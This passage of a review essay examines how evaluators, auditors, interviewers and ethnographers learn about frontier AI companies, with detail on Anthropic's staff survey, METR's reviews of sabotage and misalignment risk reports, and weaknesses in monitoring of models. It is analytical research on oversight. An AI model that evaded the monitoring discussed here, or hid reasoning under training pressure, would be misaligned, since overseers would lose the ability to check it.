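Evaluators may also have very little time. Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. The guideline in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is 20 business days for most evaluations. In a few days, evaluators can run existing tests, but they will struggle to design new ones for that model or to find out whether a strange result comes from the model or from a mistake in the test. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge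 that some recent evaluations allowed more time and gave access to the model's reasoning, but they describe access as inconsistent and the usual period as days rather than weeks.

Companies have some good reasons to limit evaluators' access. Detailed data about a model's outputs can reveal its size and design, and an evaluator given a version that never refuses requests could misuse it. Staff also have to set up and supervise the work, which could delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think practices from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site rooms for reading confidential documents, could probably solve most of these problems.

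In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information. The contracts are usually private, so outsiders can't tell how often a company has used this influence. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate frontier models, including Apollo Research and METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. They are well placed to know how companies treat evaluators, but their employers might benefit if companies had to commission more audits.

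Both papers mainly argue for changes. The European code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what evaluators should get in each case, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. They suggest that black-box access and a little background information might be enough for a minor update. For a model much more capable than earlier ones, they suggest full access to its internal workings and comprehensive information about how the company trained and tested it.

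Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches current best practice. At the highest, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but they say this is not yet feasible. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire once the system has changed too much for them to remain valid.

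To make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want companies and auditors to look urgently for other ways of paying for audits. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of evaluators drew up their own minimum conditions in 2025, covering access to models, payment that depends on the outcome, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest.

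Auditors in New York lacked common standards and guaranteed access to data, which supports the case for both. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. New York's experience suggests that this body would have to inspect audits on its own initiative, because people who never see an audit, or cannot tell that its scores are random, cannot know that they should complain.

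## Evidence from inside frontier AI companies

There is very little independent research on how people who build models at frontier AI companies do their work. Researchers can contact them directly, but few agree to be interviewed. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) cites two recent interview studies on its subject, one with eight participants and the other with five. Most other evidence comes from the companies or from reviewers they have given access. Outside evaluators also need a company's permission to test its unreleased models.

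Some of the existing interviews are about beliefs. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked what the first human-level AI would look like, whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and what mistakes the safety community had made. The standard questions did not cover what people do in a working day or how an employer decides that a model is safe to release. The interviews are therefore evidence of what some safety experts believed at the time, but offer little evidence of what they did. McLean also warns that if seven participants hold a view, the other ten do not necessarily reject it, because not every topic came up in every interview. The same caution applies to many interview studies.

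### What researchers expect companies to do with their best models

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. Seven of the 25 worked at a frontier company (defined in the paper as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, and the rest worked for other companies or nonprofits.

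The researchers found 15 participants through publications and conference workshops and the other 10 through contacts and snowball sampling. To avoid hearing only from like-minded people, they asked early participants to suggest others who might disagree with them. But many participants had written about self-improving AI or were known for thinking about it, so they probably took the idea more seriously than most AI researchers do.

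The study was about AI that can contribute meaningfully to building frontier models. If each such system helps design a better one, progress might become very fast. Twenty of the 25 participants called this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Field and colleagues also asked whether a company that had such a system would sell access to it. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected the company to keep the system to itself, four expected it to release the system, and six thought it would depend on things like the company's culture or what the government did. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 participants expecting companies or governments to keep advanced systems increasingly to themselves. That question is slightly different, but Field and colleagues do not explain the gap between the two figures, so the lower one is safer to quote. They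 also had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read the transcripts and sort participants into these categories.

In 12 of the interviews, participants said that selling a system capable of AI research would help competitors catch up. In ten, they mentioned the shortage of computing power, since a company cannot use the same chips for its customers and its own research at the same time. One former frontier researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

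The main opposing argument, raised in ten interviews, was financial. A start-up founder said the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. Others expected the state to step in, and one researcher at a frontier company said "the FBI would raid them". A doctoral student predicted a compromise in which a company trains a large model, never releases it, and sells cheaper models that have learned from it.

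These are forecasts, even when they come from insiders. A research scientist may know which models colleagues use this month but have no say in what the company sells next year. Some later evidence fits them. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included notes on how the company dealt with unreleased models. But a company that holds a model back for a few months of testing may still release it.

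One participant from a nonprofit called internal-only use a big risk factor because outsiders have less information about it. If a company never sells a model, academics cannot test it and customers cannot complain about it. Outsiders must rely on what the company publishes, what its staff will tell them, and what a reviewer is allowed to see.

Staff at frontier companies seem willing to discuss the danger in general. All seven said they and their colleagues regularly talked about AI improving itself, and one was impressed that leaders raised the subject themselves. Academics described the opposite, and a doctoral student said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

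Participants explained this difference in several ways. A former frontier researcher said that people inside the companies had seen earlier arguments about AI's limits turn out to be false. More sceptical participants said that the companies depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. People who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to take a job at such a company. The interviews cannot separate these explanations, and all may be partly right.

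However, open talk about self-improving AI is only weak evidence of candour. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive has publicly named the speed-up of AI research as his first concern, so an employee who agrees with him takes no risk. It is harder to tell a manager or an interviewer that the model due for release next week has not had enough testing.

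### Anthropic's study of its own engineers

A company can study its own staff much more easily than an outsider can. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff working with Claude Code, its coding assistant. It published the results as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). The study is mainly about productivity, but it is also relevant to safety because people who use Claude to write code have to notice when the code is wrong.

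On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They recalled that a year earlier the figures were 28% and 20%. More than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. They gave Claude tasks that were dull or easy to check, and mostly kept design decisions for themselves.

Some interviewees worried that as they wrote less code, they would gradually lose the skills they need to check it. A security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way" and that only an experienced person would have recognised as a problem. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but thought they were learning faster.

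Staff also stepped in less in the transcripts. Between February and August 2025, the average number of messages from a person fell from 6.2 to 4.1 per transcript, and the longest run of actions Claude took without a person's input rose from about 10 to about 21. Staff may have been supervising less carefully, or Claude may have needed less correction. It is impossible to tell from the transcripts alone, because an engineer may read the code closely after the session ends.

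Sixty-eight people volunteered in response to a general invitation on the company's internal chat, as did 64 of the 207 people whom the researchers messaged directly. The interviewees were the first 53 to respond. Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply and that staff may have exaggerated Claude's benefits because their answers were not anonymous. The lack of anonymity also makes their worries about supervision more believable, since they had little reason to invent them to please an employer that sells Claude.

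The models in the study are now well out of date. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Tokenfeed, a news site, reports that 130 employees in a later internal survey estimated the gain at about fourfold, which the company also considers somewhat high. If engineers produce several times as much code, they have much more to check, so the interviewees' concern has probably become more pressing.

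### Sixteen opinions as safety evidence

In February 2026, Anthropic used the opinions of its staff in deciding whether its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Under Anthropic's safety policy, a model with that ability would need stronger safeguards.

Anthropic would normally have settled this with automated tests, but Opus 4.6 did too well on them. It scored 0.613 on a set of research tasks, above the 0.6 limit the company had set for ruling the ability out. In another test it made a piece of code run 427 times faster, and a 300-fold gain was supposed to represent 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence and that its decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

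Anthropic surveyed staff on whether better tools and supporting software could, within three months, turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. It included people who maintain its infrastructure as well as researchers, so that it would not hear only from the most enthusiastic users. Some respondents drew on experience with versions of the model that predated the final one.

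Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold of being able to replace a junior colleague. Staff said it could not manage a week-long, loosely defined task by itself and lacked taste in finding simple solutions. They also estimated that it raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. These answers are compatible, since a tool can speed up a person's work without being able to do the job alone, but they show why Anthropic described its case that the model fell below the threshold as "more tenuous" than for any previous model.

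The reported result of zero out of 16 also left out some people's initial answers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the survey in detail, using the question list and other material that Anthropic had not published. Five of the 16 had initially chosen something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

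One of the five never gave a second direct answer to the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply as a no. METR objected that fifteen people had said the chance was below 50% and that one had not given a direct answer. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The answer options were a bigger problem, because the lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as sixteen who put it at 1%. A company that wants to claim a catastrophe is very unlikely mainly needs to know whether people's estimates are closer to 1% or 45%.

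METR also thought the wording might have nudged people towards a reassuring answer. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers made the model look more capable. Following up is a normal interview practice, and people who misread a question should have a chance to correct their answer. But if one of the other eleven had ticked "unlikely" after imagining too high a threshold, nobody would have found out. METR rated this a minor problem because the summaries it received gave no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had not seen the conversations.

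METR also doubted that staff could judge these things accurately, even if nobody influenced them. In its own trial of developer productivity, experienced programmers had overestimated how much AI was helping them. Predicting what a model might do with better tools seems harder still, especially for people who had not used it much. METR listed the small number of respondents as a further, minor weakness.

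Some of METR's objections would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that a model could be dangerous well before that point. If AI ran every experiment and people only chose the direction of the research, progress might still speed up enormously. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development, but gave little argument for this.

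METR recommended that future surveys include more people, use neutral wording, and report how long each respondent had used the model and what access they had. It also wanted surveys to offer an answer such as "<1% chance", or a blank for any percentage. It advised Anthropic to track other signs of faster progress, such as how efficiently its training methods used computing power.

METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of customer use without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research. Anthropic had also sent examples of the model's mistakes. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Anthropic's conclusion about the model therefore appears to have been right, but the survey did little to support it.

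The comments may have been the most useful part of the survey because other people can check them, unlike the tick-box answers. When an engineer says that the model loses track of a large codebase or cannot revise a plan, someone else can look for examples and see whether the complaint is fair.

### How Anthropic's later report handled the question

By August 2026 Anthropic had changed the threshold. According to a LessWrong post about that month's risk report, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, the company now asked whether progress was twice as fast as before AI helped with the research. To answer this, it plotted how quickly its models' abilities had grown. This is closer to what METR had asked for, since it relies on measurements and would detect a dangerous speed-up before AI had replaced anyone.

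The new method still relied heavily on judgement. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa writes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

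So the company had told the public which side of the threshold it was on, but not how close it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Staff interviews in METR's reviews

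METR has also tried interviewing a company's staff to check the company's claims. It first did so in the summer of 2025, when Anthropic asked it to review a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own might help bring about a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail.

METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that METR knew of any unusual feature that would make the model more capable, and that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. This is a good design because employees who do not know the official answers cannot simply repeat them. METR also asked Anthropic to let staff read the answers internally, which might have led someone to point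 out a mistake.

Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published its review. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies with the company's answers. METR did not claim that this offered much reassurance, and one interview offers very little about a company of that size.

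METR uncovered an error by asking Anthropic for details. Anthropic had first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalised for what it writes may learn to leave things out, and reviewers then learn less from reading its reasoning. After METR's request, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

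Nothing in METR's account suggests that the first answer was dishonest. Whoever wrote it probably believed it, and their colleagues may have too. If so, METR could have interviewed ten employees and heard the same mistake from all of them. Interviews can reveal that a company is saying something its staff know to be false, but they are much less likely to reveal an error in a claim that nobody at the company has checked.

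More reviews followed in 2026. METR (2026) examined an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot exercise on the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had left out no redacted information important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

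Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), all of METR, had much less inside evidence for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the private version of the August report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of the company's safeguards.

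After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the August report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have rated the monitoring too highly, with no way of knowing it. Companies have good reason to keep such examples private, since publishing them might help someone evade the monitoring. But a reviewer who has seen them can tell the public whether they make the monitoring look stronger or weaker.

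METR's most thorough study of a company from the inside took place at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR placed the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that they looked at employee surveys and results for unreleased models, though their access to the company's systems had some limits. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models for the work.

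METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. The main estimate is based on test scores and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable choices in the analysis.

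Readers can't tell how much the interviews contributed. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it included a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

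This is much better than a tick-box survey of 16 people, because the people asking the questions did not work for the company and could compare the answers with its data. But the public had to trust the judgement of METR's staff in November, much as it had to trust that of Anthropic's staff in February. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement, and that talk of auditing companies is premature while they make few claims that an auditor could clearly prove or disprove.

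### What staff are free to say

All this evidence depends on people speaking frankly, and most of them have agreed to some limit on what they may say. METR signed a mutual non-disclosure agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic could also have blocked publication of METR's review of the February report and the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It redacted nothing from either, and METR wants future agreements to cover only confidential information. Even an unused power to block a review can matter, because a reviewer who hopes to be invited back may write more gently.

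Interviewers have to offer their own protections. Field and colleagues removed names and employers from their transcripts and let participants skip questions and review their quotes before publication. People are probably franker when they know they can take something back later, but they may take back the remarks their employer would most dislike without readers knowing.

Anthropic's surveys gave respondents less protection. The 132 engineers did not answer anonymously, and the company was able to directly message the staff whose answers about Opus 4.6 implied more risk. The lack of anonymity may do little harm when the question is how often someone uses Claude to fix a bug, but it matters more when an unwelcome answer could lead to extra safeguards or a delayed release.

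Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that independent reviewers check whether companies follow their own safety policies, partly by interviewing staff. They warn that employees may censor themselves, but also cite research from other fields in which employees told reviewers about problems they had not mentioned to senior management. Whether staff speak openly presumably depends on whether they believe that the reviewer will protect them and that the company will not retaliate.

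A lack of complaints through formal reporting channels is also hard to interpret. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the sabotage report or the work behind it. Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no complaints of non-compliance related to sabotage. There may have been nothing to complain about, or employees may not have trusted the channel. Anthropic's answer doesn't distinguish between these explanations, a problem that also arose with the New York employers that posted no audit.

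Some frontier staff have said publicly that they do not trust internal channels for raising concerns. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they mostly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated. Thirteen self-selected signers cannot show how widespread this distrust was, but the confidentiality agreements they describe would restrict any colleague who signed one.

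In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over contact with an outside evaluator (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). The company announced on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

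The three researchers reject that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company that works on powerful models needs to control sensitive information, and an employee can break a rule while doing useful safety work. But the effect on other staff is the same whichever side is right. An OpenAI employee whom METR invites to an interview now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that, by one side's account, involved how they talked to METR. Unless the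 company makes very clear what staff may say to an evaluator, a cautious person will say less or decline the interview.

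## Fieldwork and observation inside organisations

A researcher who sits in on a company's meetings depends less on what staff are willing to say afterwards. She can also notice that a subject never comes up, which is hard for an interviewer because asking about a subject brings it up. Even willing staff cannot always describe how they work. A researcher who studies AI teams reports on EPIC, a site for ethnographers in industry, that developers dominated teams building a first demonstration, and that business concerns took over as the system advanced. The participants could not really explain this when asked directly.

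Few researchers get to observe work inside companies. Passi and Jackson (2018), in *Trust in Data Science*, note that most research on how data scientists work took place in academic and research settings, because companies restrict access and require confidentiality. For example, Engdahl did fieldwork for *Pixels and Weights* in several computer vision research labs. Observation also takes longer than interviewing, since an interview takes an hour and an observer may need a desk for six months. During that time the observer will hear a lot that the company would rather keep private.

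### Forsythe among the builders of expert systems

By the late 1980s the anthropologist Diana Forsythe was studying researchers who built expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to reproduce a specialist's judgement. Roy's MIT student paper, *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, describes how the builder, a "knowledge engineer" who was usually a graduate student, sat down with an expert and slowly turned the expert's reasoning into rules.

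Knowledge engineers therefore had to interview people, and Forsythe thought they did it poorly. Forsythe and Buchanan (1989), in *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems*, reported problems with how the engineers asked questions and how they thought about the task. In Roy's summary of Forsythe's work, the engineers assumed that everything useful was in the expert's head, and often treated one expert as representative of a whole field. They relied on interviews alone, whereas an anthropologist would also have watched the expert at work and compared what the expert did with what the expert said.

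In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), Forsythe compared how engineers described their work with what she saw them do. She argued that they used the word "work" very selectively and systematically left out parts of what they did. They were just as selective when they studied experts. The resulting systems had gaps and could fail suddenly on cases slightly outside what they covered, which people in the field called falling off the "knowledge cliff". Builders saw this as a purely technical problem, but Forsythe thought their own assumptions were partly to blame. Interviews alone would probably have missed the omissions, because an interviewer who hasn't seen the work can't tell what a description of it leaves out.

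Her explanation of why the engineers thought this way is less secure. Roy objects that they had to express everything as formal rules, so their narrow idea of knowledge may have come from the tool. Roy adds that other AI researchers openly discussed what such rules leave out. If Roy is right, Forsythe saw the habits of one kind of lab rather than of AI as a whole. She also had ties to the field she was studying. Buchanan built expert systems, and one of her essays in *Studying Those Who Study Us* is about doing fieldwork in her parents' field. Those connections may have helped her get access, though they may also have made it harder to be blunt. Her published criticism is still blunt.

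### How a business goal becomes a prediction target

Samir Passi gained access to a large American e-commerce company by applying for a job as a data scientist. He went through the usual technical interviews and made clear that he was there to do research. The human resources and legal departments vetted his plans. The company could decide what data he collected, but he and his co-authors kept control of the analysis. Between June and November 2017 he led two projects, took part in several others, held more than 50 interviews and wrote over 400 pages of notes.

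*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) follows one of the projects that Passi did not lead. Passi and Jackson evidently describe the same project, since the dates, events and quotations match, though the pseudonyms differ.

A subsidiary of the company collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some staff judged quality by a person's salary, and others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. Eventually they agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Since dealers had different rules, the data scientists planned to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve the loan.

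They needed records of past approvals for that, but few dealers shared them. They turned to credit scores, but the law prevented the company from getting anyone's exact score without consent, and it had ranges for only about a tenth of its leads. The data scientists tried to predict the rest. Suppliers used different ranges, so one might put a score of 490 in the range 476–525 and another in 451–500. Then business analysts pointed out that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan. This simplified the task, because a model now had to predict only whether someone's score was above or below 500.

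Each change was a sensible response to a practical difficulty, but together they changed who had a chance of getting a loan. The first plan would have sent most people to some dealer, while the last might have kept people scoring below 500 from ever reaching one, even if dealers had financed similar people before. Passi and Barocas do not claim that the first plan was fairer. It would have reproduced the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, whereas a fixed cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they usually turned away. The staff never explicitly debated the ethics of either plan.

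In November an analyst told Passi that the project had failed because people have bad credit for thousands of reasons and the data captured few of them. That explains why a model struggled to separate people with credit scores just above 500 from people just below it, but not why the staff had failed at their original aim of finding better leads. Passi knew the original aim because he had been there since June. An interviewer who arrived in November would probably have assumed that the company had set out to predict credit scores.

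Some decisions left no trace. At one meeting, a data scientist said that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month, which he took for an error he needed to fix. Two senior colleagues replied that well-paid people can have debts or go bankrupt too, and told him to leave the data alone. If they had missed that meeting, he might have altered or removed the records of real applicants, and nobody would have had a reason to mention it to an interviewer.

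Passi also heard reasons that people might not give in an interview. On another project, only about 30% of the customers a model predicted would cancel a service did so. The director of data science proposed giving the business team a list of customers ranked by risk instead of yes-or-no labels. Such a list may well be more useful, but one reason he gave was that "by doing this we deemphasize the 30%".

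Readers of an ethnography depend heavily on what its authors choose to include. Passi and Barocas report that the loan model did at best slightly better than a coin flip, and that the company halted the project. Passi and Jackson report that the data scientist reached 76% accuracy by deleting everyone in the 476–525 range, and their account ends with him going back to work on the model. Both may be right, since a model does better once the hardest cases are gone, but the cut-off mattered most for the people near 500. Someone who read only one of the papers would miss either the deletion or the failure.

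Passi's job also affected what he heard. Business staff saw him as one of the data scientists and were reluctant to criticise them in front of him, saying things like "your team did its best". He also changed the company a little. He and his co-author found that staff rarely wrote down why they had chosen certain data or models, and started a system for recording those reasons. All of this happened at one company in 2017, though Passi and Barocas saw similar patterns in the company's other projects.

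### Meetings where responsible AI hardly came up

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed a technology organisation that, apparently unlike Passi's company, asked its data scientists to think about fairness. It had a governance team to promote responsible AI (the "RAI" of the title), and the researchers came to help improve its templates, checklists and audits. Between April and November 2023 they shadowed three governance meetings, eight project meetings and four sessions in which a governance team member worked with a data scientist, about 22 hours in total. They also interviewed five people and spoke informally with two others.

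The governance team had written step-by-step instructions and training materials, and it coached people individually. Yet responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings that teams had invited governance staff to. One data scientist completed only the part of a design template on data sources, which she needed for her current task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team filled in its templates retrospectively to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns after several project meetings, the data scientist immediately said there were none.

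Nahar and colleagues concluded that better templates would do little for people who saw no reason to use them. Interviews might have revealed part of this, since one developer said she would use the templates only if she had to. But people who volunteer for interviews about responsible AI tend to care about it already, and an interviewer cannot count how often nobody mentions it in a meeting. Siva, the director in Ali and colleagues' study, saw no need for his company's fairness team, and his view may be more common than earlier interviews suggest.

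The observations come from one organisation, which did not let the researchers record anything. The researchers saw only meetings and working sessions, so they may have missed concerns raised in informal conversation. They had come to promote the practices that the data scientists were ignoring, so they may have been quick to see indifference where a project carried little risk. They suspect that news coverage had led people to associate fairness with race and gender, and so to dismiss it when a project involved neither. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

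### Stories meant to get people's attention

Nahar and colleagues then designed a tool for "non-champions", their name for practitioners with no particular commitment to responsible AI. The tool presents "sticky stories", short fictional accounts of harm caused by the practitioner's own system. In one, maintenance software starts putting off repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift breaks down and traps David, the only employee who uses it, for hours.

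The researchers wanted each story to be surprising, concrete, severe and relevant to the reader's work, and they wanted the set of stories to be diverse. They took these qualities mainly from *Made to Stick*, a book about why people remember some ideas and forget others. They also drew on a theory of adult learning in which people reconsider a belief only after something unsettles it.

The user describes the system and its purpose. A language model then lists people the system might affect, including some its developers would probably overlook, such as film producers for a film recommender. It writes a story for each combination of these people and four kinds of harm. Next it writes less predictable versions, using the first drafts as examples of what to avoid. The program groups similar stories and picks from the smallest groups, where the unusual ones are likely to be. Finally, the model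 makes the stories more concrete and severe, and selects the two worst.

To test whether this effort was worthwhile, the researchers compared 120 sticky stories with 120 that the same model had written from a single prompt. A language model rated 78% of the sticky stories surprising, against 35% of the plain ones, and 99% severe, against 68%. It rated fewer of them relevant (89% against 98%), and the researchers acknowledge that some were overdramatic. The model that rated the stories had also written most of the text, but its ratings largely matched a researcher's on 30 further stories.

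They then tried the stories on 29 practitioners. They advertised a study of how to evaluate machine learning and did not emphasise responsible AI, to avoid recruiting only people who were already keen on it. Each participant looked for possible harms in one of their own projects, using two sections of Microsoft's impact assessment form. Everyone did the first section without stories, and for the second, some participants saw two plain stories while the others saw two sticky ones.

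| Average per participant | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first section (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second section (with stories) | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first section | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in the second section | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second section | 0.31 | 1.38 |

One participant, who worked on code generation, spent two minutes on the first section and listed no harms. This person called a sticky story "very implausible", but then accepted that such a system could be biased towards English. Five participants were already committed to responsible AI, and the type of story made little difference to them.

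Practice alone cannot explain the gap between the groups, because both had done the first section without stories. But time is a poor measure of thought, since people also slow down when confused. The new categories of harm are better evidence, although a longer list is not necessarily a better one. The tool selects stories by severity rather than likelihood, so a team that took them too literally might neglect common accidents while preparing for a spectacular one.

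A researcher also listened while each participant thought aloud, which probably made everyone more diligent than they would be at work. Two months later the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking labels more strictly, while the other three had done little. People who had changed something may have been more willing to reply. The researchers do not report taking the stories back to the project meetings they had shadowed, where they could easily have seen whether anyone now brought up responsible AI.

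### Researchers who study their own community, and one they don't belong to

Much of the discussion about what makes AI safe takes place outside any single organisation. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and tie the community's moral convictions to its claims about AI. For instance, a newcomer might read an argument on a forum, see it reflected in a forecast and then enter a competition to develop it. In an interview, that person could sincerely describe the forecast as independent support for the argument. Someone who looks at the forum, the forecast and the competition together can more easily see how they are connected.

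Public forums and competitions show what members write for one another, but much less about how an engineer at a company tests a model. Conclusions with a shared origin can still be right, so it is more useful to ask whether anyone outside the circle checks them. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for signs of such checks in ten alignment papers. Nine seriously discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Navaie coded this pilot study alone and included no papers from other parts of AI, where independent checks may be just as rare.

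*Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026) studies AI research communities through collaborative autoethnography, in which a group of researchers analyse their own experiences. The three researchers, all graduate students at American universities, recorded 16 hours of discussion over six months. Each looked for themes in the notes separately, and they then agreed on three episodes that illustrated the main themes.

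The first episode took place in an introductory data science course. For an assignment on predicting insurance risk from medical records, students had to remove people whose data were far from the norm. A discussion question asked who those people were and how leaving them out might harm them, but the rest of the assignment still used the reduced data. A program did the grading, so students had no one to raise objections with. The authors write that they belonged to the groups they were deleting. At the time they put their discomfort down to inexperience, and a busy term made it easy to set aside.

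The homework exercise closely resembles what the data scientist at Passi's company did with everyone who scored between 476 and 525. Someone who learns as a student that awkward cases are noise may not see deleting them at work as a decision, and so would have nothing to report to an interviewer. An interviewer asking data scientists about ethics would also be unlikely to ask about their homework.

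Raman and colleagues say openly that they began with a feeling of not belonging in their field, and wanted to explain it and help others resist it. They tell the story as "we", so readers cannot tell which of them took the course, and they do not give the professor's side. There may have been a good reason to remove some of the records, such as typing errors. They also relied on memory rather than notes taken during the course, so their account is closer to an interview than to fieldwork.

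## Surveys, repeated interviews and reviews of many studies

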